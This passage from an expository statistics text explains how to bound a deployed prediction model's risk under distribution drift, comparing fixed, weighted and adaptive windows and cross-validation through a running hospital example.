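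In 1992 Bartlett introduced a more general model, in which the joint distribution of inputs and labels may drift and the labels may be noisy. Here $D$ limits the total variation distance between consecutive distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. In *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, Barve and Long showed that a learner in this model can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best function in the family if drift is at most of order $\varepsilon^3/\nu$, again apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no learner can tolerate drift of more than order $\varepsilon^3/\nu$. Long later removed the logarithmic factor, which gives an error of order $(\nu D)^{1/3}$. A richer family needs a longer window because the learner has to estimate many risks at once. For one fixed version, $\nu$ drops out and the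 error is of order $D^{1/3}$, as in the hospital example.

The square root appears in the noise-free case because the sampling error then falls in proportion to $1/w$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt w$. The same happens at the hospital when harms are rare. If no deaths of the kind described earlier occur, the sampling allowance is about $3/(nw)$, and the best window is $\sqrt{6/(nD)}$. With a drift limit of 1 in 10,000 a week, this is 17 weeks, and the bound is 1.8 in 1,000. The earlier choice of fifteen weeks was therefore close to the best, and no window length would have lowered the bound to 1 in 1,000.

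### Why no method does better in the worst case

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, explain why no method can improve on the rate that averaging achieves. They consider populations that are identical until some recent date and then drift in different directions. Data from before that date can't be used to tell which direction the drift took. If the drift began very recently, there are too few later cases to tell the directions apart, but the populations are still close together, so confusing them causes little error. If it began long ago, the populations are far apart, but there are enough later cases to identify the real one. The worst case is therefore a starting date between these extremes.

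Suppose the hospital's risk was 8% until three weeks ago. Since then it has either risen by half a point a week, to 8.5%, 9.0% and 9.5%, or fallen at the same pace, so the current risk is 10% or 6%. The last three weeks would contain about 54 errors if the risk rose and 42 if it fell, with a standard deviation of six or seven. Even the best method would pick the wrong direction from these 600 cases about one time in six. Any figure the hospital reports is at least two points from one of the two possible current risks. So for any method, there is at least one direction in which the estimate is off by two points or more about one time in six.

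Drift can force an error of order $D^{1/3}$ on average over a long period, not just once. Mazzetto and Upfal show this by constructing a population that repeatedly drifts away from its starting point and returns. Each excursion has its own direction, so earlier excursions don't help with the present one.

The result assumes nothing about the drift except a limit per period, an assumption that Mazzetto and Upfal call very pessimistic. If the risk alternates weekly between 8.0% and 8.5%, it is never more than half a point from any past value, yet a limit of half a point per week would allow a gap of four points over eight weeks. They therefore also derive rates for drift that accumulates more slowly, where the distance to the population $j$ periods ago is at most $Dj^{a}$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. The error is then of order $D^{1/(2a+1)}$. If the hospital could justify $a=\tfrac12$, so that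 risk can move by one point in four weeks instead of two, its best window under the binomial approximation would be ten weeks, and the total allowance would fall from 2.8 points to 2.1.

### Sudden breaks and seasons

If the population was very different before a sudden break and has been stable since, the best window covers all the data since the break. The estimate is then as good as one from the same number of cases in a population that never changed. Han and colleagues use this scenario as one of their standard cases.

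Suppose a new records system raised the risk from 8% to 13% three weeks ago. With errors at their expected numbers and no other drift, the exact binomial bound is 17.6% from the latest week and 15.5% from all three weeks since the change. An eight-week window gives 11.2%, which is below both the true risk and the hospital's limit. The usual drift allowance would not correct this bound, because the jump exceeded the half-point limit the allowance is based on.

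If slow drift continues after the break, cases still become less useful as they age. With a break 20 weeks ago and drift of up to half a point a week since then, the hospital should use only about the last four weeks. If the break is small, it can be worth including cases from before it. One week after a jump of at most half a point, adding the three weeks before the jump introduces a bias of at most 0.4 points but lowers the exact binomial sampling allowance from 3.9 points to 1.8. To do this, the hospital needs to know the jump's date and its largest possible size. If it has to find the date from the error rates, it faces the harder problem of choosing a window from the data.

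Seasonal change can make last year's cases more useful than last month's. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) studies how to weight data for model selection. It finds that favouring recent data is right when populations move steadily further apart. When earlier conditions return, the right weights depend on the path the population has taken.

To use last year's cases, the hospital needs a separate limit, $S$, on how much risk can differ between the same week in consecutive years, because its weekly limit would allow a change of 26 points over 52 weeks. It can then take five weeks centred on the same date last year, since the outcomes from the weeks after that date are also known. These weeks are on average 1.2 weeks from that date, so their drift allowance is $S+0.6$ points, compared with 1.5 points for the latest five weeks. Both windows hold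 1,000 cases, so last year's is better if $S$ is below 0.9 points.

At exactly 0.9 points the two windows are equally good, and the hospital gains by pooling them because the number of cases doubles while the drift allowance stays at 1.5 points. The exact binomial bound falls from 11.1% to 10.6%. The current version probably did not exist last winter, so staff would have to run it on stored inputs that its developer had not used.

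### Weights that decay with age

A hard window gives full weight to a case from four weeks ago and none to a case from five weeks ago. The hospital could instead let the weights fall gradually. Let $\omega_j$ be the share of the total weight given to the week $j$ weeks ago. The weighted error rate then has the variance of a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\sum_j\omega_j^2}$$

cases, if the variance per case is constant. This is the effective number of cases. Hoeffding's allowance also holds for weights fixed in advance, with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in place of the number of cases. The drift allowance is $D$ times the average age, $D\sum_j j\,\omega_j$.

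The most common scheme multiplies the weight by a constant factor $\gamma$ for each further week back. *Anytime Tail Averaging* (2019) notes that this exponential average has the same variance as a plain average over $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ observations. With $\gamma=0.6$ and a long record, the hospital has four effective weeks, or 800 effective cases. The average age is $1/(1-\gamma)=2.5$ weeks, which makes the drift allowance 1.25 points. A hard four-week window has the same effective sample size and drift allowance, and this match holds for every $\gamma$. If the hospital knows only a weekly drift limit, exponential weights therefore give no better bound than a hard window.

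One week after a sudden break, the exponential average gives the new population 40% of the weight, while the four-week window gives it 25%. After four weeks, the window contains only cases from the new population, but the exponential average still gives 13% of its weight to cases from before the break. If the risk had jumped by five points, those older cases would bias the estimate by 0.65 points.

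Linear weights do slightly better than either. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a 2025 paper on decisions from nonstationary data, the optimal weights under linear drift fall linearly with age until they reach zero. The same shape minimises the hospital's total allowance. Weights in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1 have an average age of two weeks, like a hard three-week window, but they give 667 effective cases instead of 600. Under the binomial approximation, this lowers the total from 2.82 points to 2.73. The hard window is still the better choice here, because the gain is too small to justify losing the exact binomial bound, which requires a simple count of errors rather than a weighted sum.

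Other kinds of drift require different weights on past data. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats changes as random fluctuations whose statistical pattern stays the same over time. It models the best weights as a mixture of equal weights, extra weight on the latest period, and exponential decay. Old data remain somewhat useful in that setting because the population does not drift away permanently.

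The choice between a sliding window and exponential weights also depends on convenience. *On Evaluating Stream Learning Algorithms* (Gama et al., 2013) compares the two for tracking a model's error, calling exponential weights "fading factors". Fading factors are faster and need no stored data, since each update uses only the previous average and the new loss. This matters for a payment system with millions of cases a day, but matters little for the hospital, which has to keep its cases anyway if it wants to score new versions on them.

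The best weights for estimating risk may not be the best for training the next version. In a risk estimate, a drift of one point can cause an error of one point. In training, moving the fitted model slightly away from its optimum raises the risk only in proportion to the square of the distance moved. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) shows that bounds which count drift at its full size can therefore lead developers to discard informative older data.

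### Only drift that changes the loss matters

The limit $D$ in the hospital's calculation applies to the risk of one version. Much of the theory instead assumes a limit on the change in the whole population, usually measured by total variation distance. For a loss between 0 and 1, the risk cannot change by more than this distance, so a limit on the distance can be used as $D$, but it can be much larger than necessary. If the hospital changed the format of its patient numbers, every new record would differ from every old one, and the total variation distance would be 1, the largest possible value, even though a model that ignores patient numbers would make the same errors as before.

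Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, give a geometric version of this example. Points in a plane move mostly from the upper half to the lower half, while the classifiers in the family use only the horizontal coordinate. The two populations can be almost as far apart as possible in total variation, yet the drift does not change how often any two classifiers disagree. They therefore measure drift by discrepancy, which in its most general form is the largest change in expected loss for any model in the family. Their bounds keep the same cube-root form but use this smaller distance.

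The difference is large even for ordinary drift. In the earlier example, a five-point rise in the share of older patients raised the hospital's risk by half a point, but the total variation distance was five points. If the share rose that much every week and the hospital used five points as $D$, its best window would be one week and its bound would be 16.9%. With the half-point limit, the bound would be 11.0%.

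A candidate that is wrong much more often on older patients than the incumbent would need a larger $D$ and therefore a shorter window.

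## How can the data choose the window when the drift is unknown?

The formula for the best window needs a limit on weekly drift. If the hospital sets the limit too high, its window will be too short and its estimate noisy, and if it sets the limit too low, old cases will bias the estimate. Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, add that the drift may speed up or slow down, so a limit that suits one month can be wrong the next. They also note that nobody can estimate the drift from the data when each period supplies only one case.

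The methods below compare the estimates from windows of different lengths, without trying to measure the drift. They keep a long window unless its estimate differs from a shorter window's by more than chance would explain.

### The adaptive rolling window

The method of Han and colleagues has four steps. Let $\hat R_k$ be the observed error rate in the most recent $k$ weeks.

1. Compute $\hat R_k$ for every candidate window.
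2. Compute a noise term $s_k$ for each window. This is the empirical Bernstein allowance given earlier, with a small error probability $\delta'$ and with its second part multiplied by $M$, the width of the range of the loss (1 for an error rate).
3. Compute a bias proxy for each window by comparing it with all shorter ones,
$$\hat b_k=\max_{i\le k}\big(|\hat R_k-\hat R_i|-s_k-s_i\big)_+,$$
where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero.
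4. Choose the window with the smallest sum $\hat b_k+s_k$, and report its error rate.

Without drift, the averages of two windows would rarely differ by more than the sum of their noise terms, so step 3 treats any excess as drift. The idea comes from a 2008 method by Goldenshluger and Lepski for deciding how much to smooth a noisy curve. The procedure requires storing only weekly totals, because the averages and variances of all windows can be computed from them.

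The steps imply that a short window with a bias proxy of zero is preferred to a longer one whenever their error rates differ by more than twice the short window's noise term. The longer window's noise term cancels out of the comparison.

The method estimates the risk in the latest week with known outcomes. At the hospital that is last week, so the current risk may differ from last week's by one more week of drift.

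### Three windows at the hospital

Suppose the hospital considers windows of 1, 4 and 16 weeks. The risk was 8% for twelve weeks and then jumped four weeks ago to either 17% or 13%. The table assumes that errors occur at exactly their expected rate. It uses $\delta'=0.1$ and $M=0$, as in the experiments of Han and colleagues. Setting $M=0$ removes the second part of the noise term.

| Risk after the jump | Window (weeks) | Errors / cases | Error rate (%) | Noise term (points) | Bias proxy (points) | Sum |
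|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 34 / 200 | 17.0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 17% | 4 | 136 / 800 | 17.0 | 3.3 | 0 | **3.3** |
| 17% | 16 | 328 / 3,200 | 10.25 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 13% | 1 | 26 / 200 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 13% | 4 | 104 / 800 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 13% | 16 | 296 / 3,200 | 9.25 | 1.3 | 0 | **1.3** |

After the jump to 17%, the 16-week and four-week averages differ by 6.75 points. Their noise terms account for 4.6 points of this difference, and the remaining 2.2 are enough to make the four-week window the better choice. The hospital correctly reports 17%.

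After the jump to 13%, the two averages differ by 3.75 points, less than their combined noise. The method therefore selects the 16-week window and estimates the risk at 9.25%. The hospital would conclude that the model is well within its 12% limit, although its risk has been above the limit for a month.

With these windows and this number of cases, the method detects a four-week-old jump only if it exceeds about 8.6 points. A payment company with a hundred times as many cases would have noise terms a tenth as large, and the method could detect a jump of about two-thirds of a point.

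The theory requires settings that make the method even less sensitive. With three windows and an overall error probability of 5%, they are $M=1$ and $\delta'=0.05/9$. These settings roughly double the noise term of the four-week window, and only a jump of about 20 points would make the hospital drop the 16-week window.

### How close the choice is to the best window

Han and colleagues prove an oracle inequality, which compares the method with an analyst who knows the drift in advance. Let $R$ be the risk in the latest week with outcomes, and let $b_k$ be the largest difference between $R$ and the risk in any week of the $k$-week window. With high probability, every window satisfies

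$$|\hat R_k-R|\le b_k+s_k.$$

Whenever this holds, the error rate of the chosen window $\hat k$ satisfies

$$|\hat R_{\hat k}-R|\;\le\;3\,\min_k\,(b_k+s_k).$$

The proof first shows that the bias proxy $\hat b_k$ is at most twice the true bias $b_k$. Each estimate $\hat R_j$ is within $b_j+s_j$ of $R$, so $|\hat R_k-\hat R_i|$ is at most $b_k+b_i+s_k+s_i$. Subtracting the noise terms leaves at most $b_k+b_i$, and $b_i\le b_k$ because window $i$ lies inside window $k$. Hence $\hat b_k\le 2b_k$.

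If the chosen window is longer than any given window $k$, the definition of its bias proxy limits the distance between the two estimates to $\hat b_{\hat k}+s_{\hat k}+s_k$. The chosen window has the smallest sum of bias proxy and noise term, so this distance is at most $\hat b_k+2s_k$, and therefore at most $2b_k+2s_k$. The estimate from window $k$ is itself within $b_k+s_k$ of $R$, so the chosen window's error is at most $3(b_k+s_k)$. If the chosen window is shorter than $k$, its true bias is at most $b_k$ and its noise term is at most $\hat b_k+s_k$, so its error is at most $3b_k+s_k$.

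The published theorem uses the true variance instead of the estimated one, which introduces a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of periods. Apart from such factors, the method matches the cube-root rate for bounded drift without needing the limit on the drift as an input. After a sudden break, it does about as well as an analyst who knew the date of the break and discarded all earlier data.

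These results describe how the error scales, but the constants are large for the hospital. With drift of half a point a week and an error rate near 8%, the four-week window has the smallest sum, 6.8 points under the theory's settings. The inequality then puts the estimate within about 20 points of the truth.

### Growing and cutting the window

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, solved the same problem for a family of models at once, and for data with only one case per period. Hanneke and Yang had posed it as an open question in 2019. The algorithm starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window. At each stage it compares the average loss over the last $r$ cases with the average over the last $2r$, taking the largest difference across the family. It stops at $r$ when this difference exceeds $4S(r,\delta)$, where $S$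 bounds the sampling error of all the windows at once and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt r$.

Doubling the window always reduces the sampling error, so it can do harm only if the added cases come from a noticeably different population. If the two windows' averages agree, the larger window's error bound is no worse than the smaller one's. If they disagree, the drift within the last $2r$ cases must be larger than $S(r,\delta)$, and every longer window includes that drift. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off between noise and drift. When there is no drift, not knowing this in advance worsens the error bound only through an iterated logarithm of the number of cases.

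The algorithm can also use a longer window when the population changes at every step but keeps returning to near its present state, as when the risk alternated between 8.0% and 8.5%. It keeps doubling the window because the averages agree, whereas an analyst who relied on the limit on change per step would stop at a short window.

The constants are again too large for the hospital. For one version with a 0-or-1 loss and $\delta=0.05$, standard bounds on the sampling error give a stopping threshold of 51 points at 1,024 cases. The averages over $r$ and $2r$ cases share half their data, so they cannot differ by more than 50 points. The algorithm could not stop before 2,048 cases, or ten weeks, even if every recent prediction were wrong. To react to a five-point difference between the averages, it would need windows of 131,072 cases, which would take the hospital more than twelve years to collect.

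ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is an older and widely used method that works in the opposite direction. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in 2007 in *Learning from Time-Changing Data with Adaptive Windowing*. It adds each new case to the window and then looks at every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, it discards the oldest cases and checks again. For parts with $n_0$ and $n_1$ cases out of $n$, the threshold is

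$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\Big)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}.$$

If the risk has been constant throughout the window, ADWIN cuts it at any one step with probability at most $\delta$. If the true averages of two parts of the window differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, ADWIN discards the older part with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the hospital's 16-week record, with a jump four weeks ago, the threshold at $\delta=0.05$ is 10.2 points, so ADWIN would miss both jumps in the table. A variant that uses the observed variance is more sensitive.

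Under steady drift, the two halves of a window differ by an amount proportional to its length, while ADWIN's threshold shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the length. ADWIN's window therefore settles at a length of about the same order, $D^{-2/3}$, as the best window for known drift.

ADWIN tests whether the risk has changed, whereas Han and colleagues compare the size of the change with the extra noise of a shorter window. With enough cases, a detector will detect a change of a tenth of a point, and discarding the older data may then make the estimate worse.

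### Experiments with the rolling window

Han and colleagues tested their method on two real datasets. In both, the task was to pick the best of several models in each period, so they applied the adaptive window to differences in loss between pairs of models. The results show how well the chosen window ranks models, but they do not measure the error in the reported risks.

The first dataset contained 118,883 machine-learning papers posted on the preprint server arXiv over 200 weeks. The task was to estimate the current share of papers on deep learning, which the researchers identified by words such as "neural" in the abstract. The candidate estimates were averages over training windows of five lengths, and only five papers a week were available for choosing between them. The second dataset contained 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months. The candidates were ten price models, one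 for each pairing of two learning algorithms with five training windows.

The table compares the adaptive window with fixed windows for choosing a model. For the topic shares, excess risk is the squared distance from the share in that week's remaining papers.

| Window for choosing a model (periods) | Topic shares: excess risk (×10⁻³) | Dubai housing: squared error of log price |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
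| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 (the whole record) | 1.9 | 0.095 |

Long windows worked better for the topic shares, which drifted slowly, and short ones for Dubai prices, which changed abruptly. In both cases, the adaptive window did better than the poorly chosen fixed windows but not as well as the best one. Its typical error on topic shares, after taking square roots, was about 4.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the best fixed window and 8.2 for a single week.

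A fixed window of 16 periods matched the adaptive one on both datasets, to the reported precision. An analyst could not have known beforehand that 16 would work this well, but two datasets are too few to show that adapting is better than sensibly choosing a fixed window of moderate length. When noise was low, the adaptive window beat all five fixed ones on simulated data that mixed large shifts, a regular cycle, a stable stretch and a random walk.

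All these results use $M=0$ and $\delta'=0.1$, whereas the theorem sets $M$ to the width of the loss range and makes $\delta'$ smaller as the record grows. With the theorem's settings, a loss between 0 and 1 and an overall error probability of 5%, the second part of the noise term in the 200th week would be 6.7 for a window with five cases, far more than the range of the loss. With 50 weeks of data it would still be 0.11. Setting $M$ to zero lets the method respond to drift in small samples, but the oracle inequality no longer applies.

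### Thresholds from the bootstrap

A method can avoid large theoretical constants by estimating the noise from the data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) does this for forecasts such as value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 5%. It builds on a method by Huang and Wang that compares windows using fixed thresholds.

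Each window gives its own forecast. To test a long window, the procedure compares its forecast with that of each shorter window and measures how much worse the long window's forecast fits the shorter window's data. It rejects the long window if any of these differences exceeds the threshold for that shorter window, and it uses the longest window it does not reject. To set a shorter window's threshold, it draws a new sample of the same size from that window's cases, with replacement, recomputes the forecast, and measures how much worse the new forecast fits the original cases than the original forecast does. It repeats this, 500 times in the simulations, and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of these differences. For data with dependence over time, the procedure resamples blocks of consecutive observations.

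When the forecast is a simple average, such as an error rate, the test compares the squared difference between the two windows' averages with the threshold. For the hospital's four-week window after the jump to 13%, the test rejects the 16-week window if the averages differ by more than about 2.0 points. They differ by 3.75 points, so the hospital would use four weeks and correctly report 13%, whereas the rolling window of Han and colleagues gave 9.25%.

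In simulations with 2,000 days and one jump in the average loss halfway through, the bootstrap method estimated value-at-risk with a mean squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.028 for the best fixed window and 0.125 for the full history. On real financial data, Li and colleagues report that the method had lower cumulative losses than fixed windows and reacted faster to the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. They describe it as generally better, though not in every scenario.

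At the 90% level, a single comparison wrongly rejects a much longer window about 10% of the time in large samples when there is no drift. But the full procedure makes many comparisons between overlapping windows, and Li and colleagues give no overall error rate for it at this level. A Bonferroni correction would provide one, but they consider it too conservative and treat the level as a tuning constant.

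Better thresholds also leave some drift undetected. If the hospital's risk had jumped from 8% to 10% four weeks ago, the 16-week and four-week averages would differ by 1.5 percentage points, below the threshold of about 1.7, so the hospital would keep all 16 weeks and report 8.5%. The exact binomial bound from that window would be 9.4%, below the true risk of 10%.

### Choosing a window or weighting by similarity

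Instead of choosing a window, one can give more weight to past cases that resemble the present one. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested this for language models whose users' requests change over time. Each response receives a risk score, for example for toxicity, and the system sets a threshold that about 10% of scores should exceed. After every response, an online rule adjusts the target, which forces the long-run exceedance rate towards 10% whatever the weights. Weights and windows can therefore affect only the rate over short stretches and how strict the threshold has to be.

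In the 150 steps after each shift, the shortest of five fixed windows did best on simulated streams, while the longest did best on a stream of 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with continuations by GPT-2, a small and old language model. The gap between the best and worst windows was 2.7 percentage points on the simulated streams and 1.4 on the toxicity stream. Choosing the window that had ranked best on other kinds of stream didn't help much, because it gave the second-longest window for the simulated streams and the second-shortest for the toxicity stream.

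On the toxicity stream, scores exceeded the threshold after a shift 9.5% of the time with similarity weighting, compared with 10.0% with a short window and 9.3% with the longest fixed window. Opoku and Banahene conclude that the gain over the short window came from a longer effective window and not at all from similarity. The weights were almost equal, since a prompt from the most toxic quarter received only 1.03 times the weight of other prompts. A version using only these weights and the online rule had 727 effective cases out of 768. When they made the weights four times more selective, the improvement never exceeded about half a point at equal strictness, except in one case that they do not claim as a finding.

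They also tested whether a measure of how unusual the current prompt was predicted when scores would exceed the threshold. It was a weak predictor on one stream, and on the toxicity stream scores exceeded the threshold less often for the most unusual prompts than for the rest. So a hospital could not safely shorten its window just because its patients had started to look different. These experiments used small models and a different task from estimating a version's risk, but they support choosing windows based on outcomes.

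### Why a well-chosen window gives no valid bound

If the hospital computed the exact binomial bound from the window chosen by one of these methods and left out the drift allowance because the data showed no drift, the bound could be too low. After the jump to 13%, the 16-week window would give a bound of 10.1%.

Slow drift causes the same failure. Suppose the risk rises by half a point a week, from 8.0% to 15.5% over 16 weeks. The average is 11.75% over all 16 weeks and 14.75% over the last four. With the settings used in the experiments, the rolling window treats this three-point difference as noise, so it chooses all 16 weeks and reports a risk just under the hospital's limit.

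Neither failure contradicts the oracle inequality. Its right-hand side contains the true bias $b_k$, which the hospital does not know. The proof shows that the bias proxy is at most twice the true bias, but a valid bound would need to limit the true bias in terms of the proxy. No such limit exists, because the proxy can be zero when the true bias is several points.

The hospital can remove the unknown quantity by applying the inequality to the one-week window, which has zero bias by definition. The error is then at most three times the noise term for a single week. This bound requires no assumption about drift, but it is worse than the bound for using the latest week alone.

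A better algorithm could not close the gap. Consider two populations.

- In the first, the risk has been 8% in all of the last 16 weeks.
- In the second, it was 8% for 15 weeks and 12% last week.

Only last week's errors can distinguish the two populations. The first produces 16 errors on average and the second 24. The probability of 16 or fewer errors is about 57% in the first and just under 5% in the second.

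Suppose a method gives a 95% upper bound on last week's risk that is valid in both populations. In the second population, the bound can be below 12% at most 5% of the time. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses, implies that any result with at most a 5% chance in the second population has at most about a 58% chance in the first. So even if the risk has been stable at 8% for months, a valid bound must be 12% or more at least about 42% of the time.

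The 16-week window would typically give a bound of 8.8% in the stable population. In the second population, the rolling-window method would usually still select 16 weeks, and the bound would be about 9.1% even though last week's risk was 12%. If last week's risk could have been anything, the hospital can do little better than the one-week bound, which is 11.9% for 16 errors and still covers only last week.

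### Confidence intervals that adapt

Statisticians found the same obstacle when estimating a curve at one point from noisy data. A smooth curve allows averaging over a wide interval, just as slow drift allows a long window, and methods such as Goldenshluger and Lepski's come close to the best possible estimate without knowing how smooth the curve is. However, Low (1997) showed in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* that a confidence interval that must also be valid for rough curves cannot, in general, be much shorter when the curve happens to be smooth. Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, worked out how much shorter it can be, which depends on how far a rough curve can depart from a smooth one at the point of interest before the difference is detectable in the data.

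Extra assumptions can make adaptation possible. Giné and Nickl (2010), in *Confidence Bands in Density Estimation*, assume that a curve's roughness at fine scales is reflected at coarser ones. The hospital could similarly assume that drift over the last few weeks always resembles the drift visible over longer periods. A sudden rise last week would violate that assumption.

Knowing the direction of drift helps only if the risk cannot have risen. Past weeks would then be at least as bad as the present one, and the bound from any window would be valid without a drift allowance. If the risk may have risen, older data alone give no upper bound on the present risk. The hospital monitors its model because the risk may rise, so it has to assume some limit on how fast.

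With such a limit, the hospital can use the data to choose the window by computing a bound for each window and reporting the lowest. By the union bound, the 95% guarantee holds if each of the bounds for the 1-, 4- and 16-week windows has 98.3% confidence and includes its own drift allowance. If the observed error rate is 8% in every window, the four-week window gives the lowest bound, 11.5%. Fixing four weeks in advance would have given 11.0%, so choosing among three windows raises the bound by half a point. However, it also lets the hospital use a different window when the error rates differ and that window gives a lower bound.

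## What bound can be put on a new version before it is used?

Feng bounds a version's risk from cases that arrived after its developer proposed it. A newly frozen version has no such cases yet, so it gets a provisional bound computed from the latest period's data by either a training-validation split or cross-validation.

### Holding out part of the data

In a training-validation split, the developer fits the version to some of the cases and scores it on the rest. The held-out cases played no part in the fitting, so the earlier bounds apply unchanged, at least for the first candidate scored on them. The drawback is that no case can be used both to train the model and to bound its risk.

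Suppose the hospital's developer holds out 40 of last week's 200 cases. Hoeffding's margin is then about 19 points, compared with 8.7 if all 200 could serve as independent test cases. The exact binomial bound is tighter but still high. If the new version makes 3 errors in the 40 cases, about as many as expected at a risk of 8%, the bound is 18.3%, or 18.8% after adding half a point for drift. Holding out 100 cases and finding 8 errors would lower the bound to 14.0% before drift, but would leave only half the cases for training.

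With 40 held-out cases, the hospital can get a bound below its 12% limit only if the version makes at most one error. A version with a true risk of 8% makes that few errors about one time in six.

Feng's correction for several versions makes the problem worse by widening the margin on each bound. In week 10, with ten versions in the pool and a total error probability of 5%, each bound must hold with probability 99.5%. Hoeffding's margin is then 26 points for a new version with 40 held-out cases and 5.8 points for a version with four weeks of monitoring data. Feng's rule approves only versions whose bound is below a threshold, so a good new version may have to wait only because it has too few scored cases.

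### Scoring every case by cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every case for both training and scoring. The developer divides the 200 cases into five folds of 40, fits a model to four of them and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Usually the developer then fits the final version to all 200 cases. If the five models together make 16 errors, the exact binomial formula gives an upper bound of 11.9%, much lower than the 18.3% from the split.

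The hospital can't simply claim that figure, because the formula assumes 200 independent tests of one model. Any two of the five models share 120 of their 160 training cases, and each case used to test one model was also used to train the other four.

The calculation can give a bound far below the true risk. In an artificial example, 100 patients needed intensive care and 100 did not, and a rule always predicts whichever outcome was rarer in its training data. Cross-validation uses 200 folds of one case each. Leaving out a patient who needed intensive care makes that outcome the rarer one, so the rule predicts it correctly. Likewise, it is correct for every patient who did not need intensive care. Cross-validation therefore finds no errors in 200 cases, and the binomial formula gives a bound of 1.5%, but the rule's true risk is 50% in a population split evenly between the two outcomes.

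Even without this problem, none of the five models is the version that will run. Each is trained on 160 cases, while the final version is trained on 200. More data usually helps, so this difference tends to make the estimate slightly pessimistic. More seriously, the average over the five models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. Suppose the procedure yields versions with risks between 6% and 10%, depending on which patients are in the training data. Cross-validation may estimate the typical 8% accurately but give little indication that this week's version has a risk of 10%.

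### When a cross-validation interval is valid

The artificial rule fails because changing one training case can reverse its prediction for everyone. Cross-validation intervals are trustworthy when the training procedure is stable, meaning that one case has little influence on the result.

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*. They consider how much the loss on a new test case changes when one training case is replaced with a fresh one, after subtracting the change in the model's overall risk. Their main condition is that the average square of this difference shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the number of cases $n$ grows, provided that the losses keep some variance. Many common methods satisfy conditions of this kind, including nearest-neighbour rules, decision trees and suitably regularised regression.

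Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains why this is enough. The loss on a patient depends partly on the patient and partly on the data that trained the model. If the procedure is stable, the second influence is so small that the cross-validated error behaves like an average of $n$ independent terms, one for each patient. The central limit theorem then applies. For an error rate $\hat R$, the approximate 95% upper bound is

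$$\hat R+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}}.$$

For 16 errors in 200 cases, this bound is 11.2%. The formula is the same as for 200 independent tests of a single model, so the naive margin is roughly right if the procedure is stable. But the formula is a large-sample approximation, and it applies to the average risk of the five fitted models. Bounds with a guarantee at a fixed sample size also exist, but they tend to be far too wide. Bayle and colleagues computed one for ridge regression, a standard regularised linear method, and its narrowest interval was 91 times as wide as their own widest interval.

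A bound on the average risk of the training procedure must allow for more variation, because a different sample of patients would have produced different models. Lei adds a term for this variation and needs a second stability condition, which limits how much the effect of one training case depends on another.

The hospital wants to know the risk of the model it has fitted. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, construct intervals for that risk by estimating the mean squared difference between the cross-validated error and the fitted model's true error, which accounts for both bias and variance. They find that in the linear model these intervals must be wider than those for the fitting procedure's average error.

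Bayle and colleagues tested their intervals on particle-physics and flight-delay data, using random forests, neural networks and regularised regression. They drew 500 training sets at each of several sizes from 700 to 11,000 cases and took the true error from the much larger source datasets. The intervals contained the true error close to 95% of the time, even with 700 cases. Intervals from a single split were also valid but much wider. The common method of repeating random splits and treating the results as independent gave intervals that contained the true error too rarely in every experiment. Bayle and colleagues were testing their own method and chose stable settings, and their smallest training set was three and a half times the size of the hospital's weekly sample.

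In less stable settings, with weaker regularisation and deeper trees, the intervals for a single method remained good. However, tests of which of two methods was better gave too many false positives, except for the test based on a single split. When two models make mostly the same errors, the difference between their losses varies little from patient to patient, so unstable fitting has a larger relative effect. A hospital should therefore be more cautious about a cross-validation result showing that a candidate beats the incumbent than about a cross-validation estimate of the candidate's own error rate.

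The theorem behind the approval rule requires each bound to hold with its stated probability at the actual sample size. Feng offers the split and cross-validation as alternatives. A split meets this requirement when used with an exact or Hoeffding bound, but the usual cross-validation interval meets it only approximately.

### Validation that runs forward in time

The theory of Bayle and colleagues and of Lei assumes that all cases come from one population. When the population drifts, random folds add an error, because each model trains on cases from after the ones it is tested on. Suppose a model errs on 8% of patients from the weeks it trained on, and its error rate rises by half a percentage point with each later week. Random folds give an estimate of 8%, because they test every model on patients from its own training weeks. Training on four weeks and testing on the fifth gives 8.5%, which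 is also the risk that a version trained up to last week would have this week.

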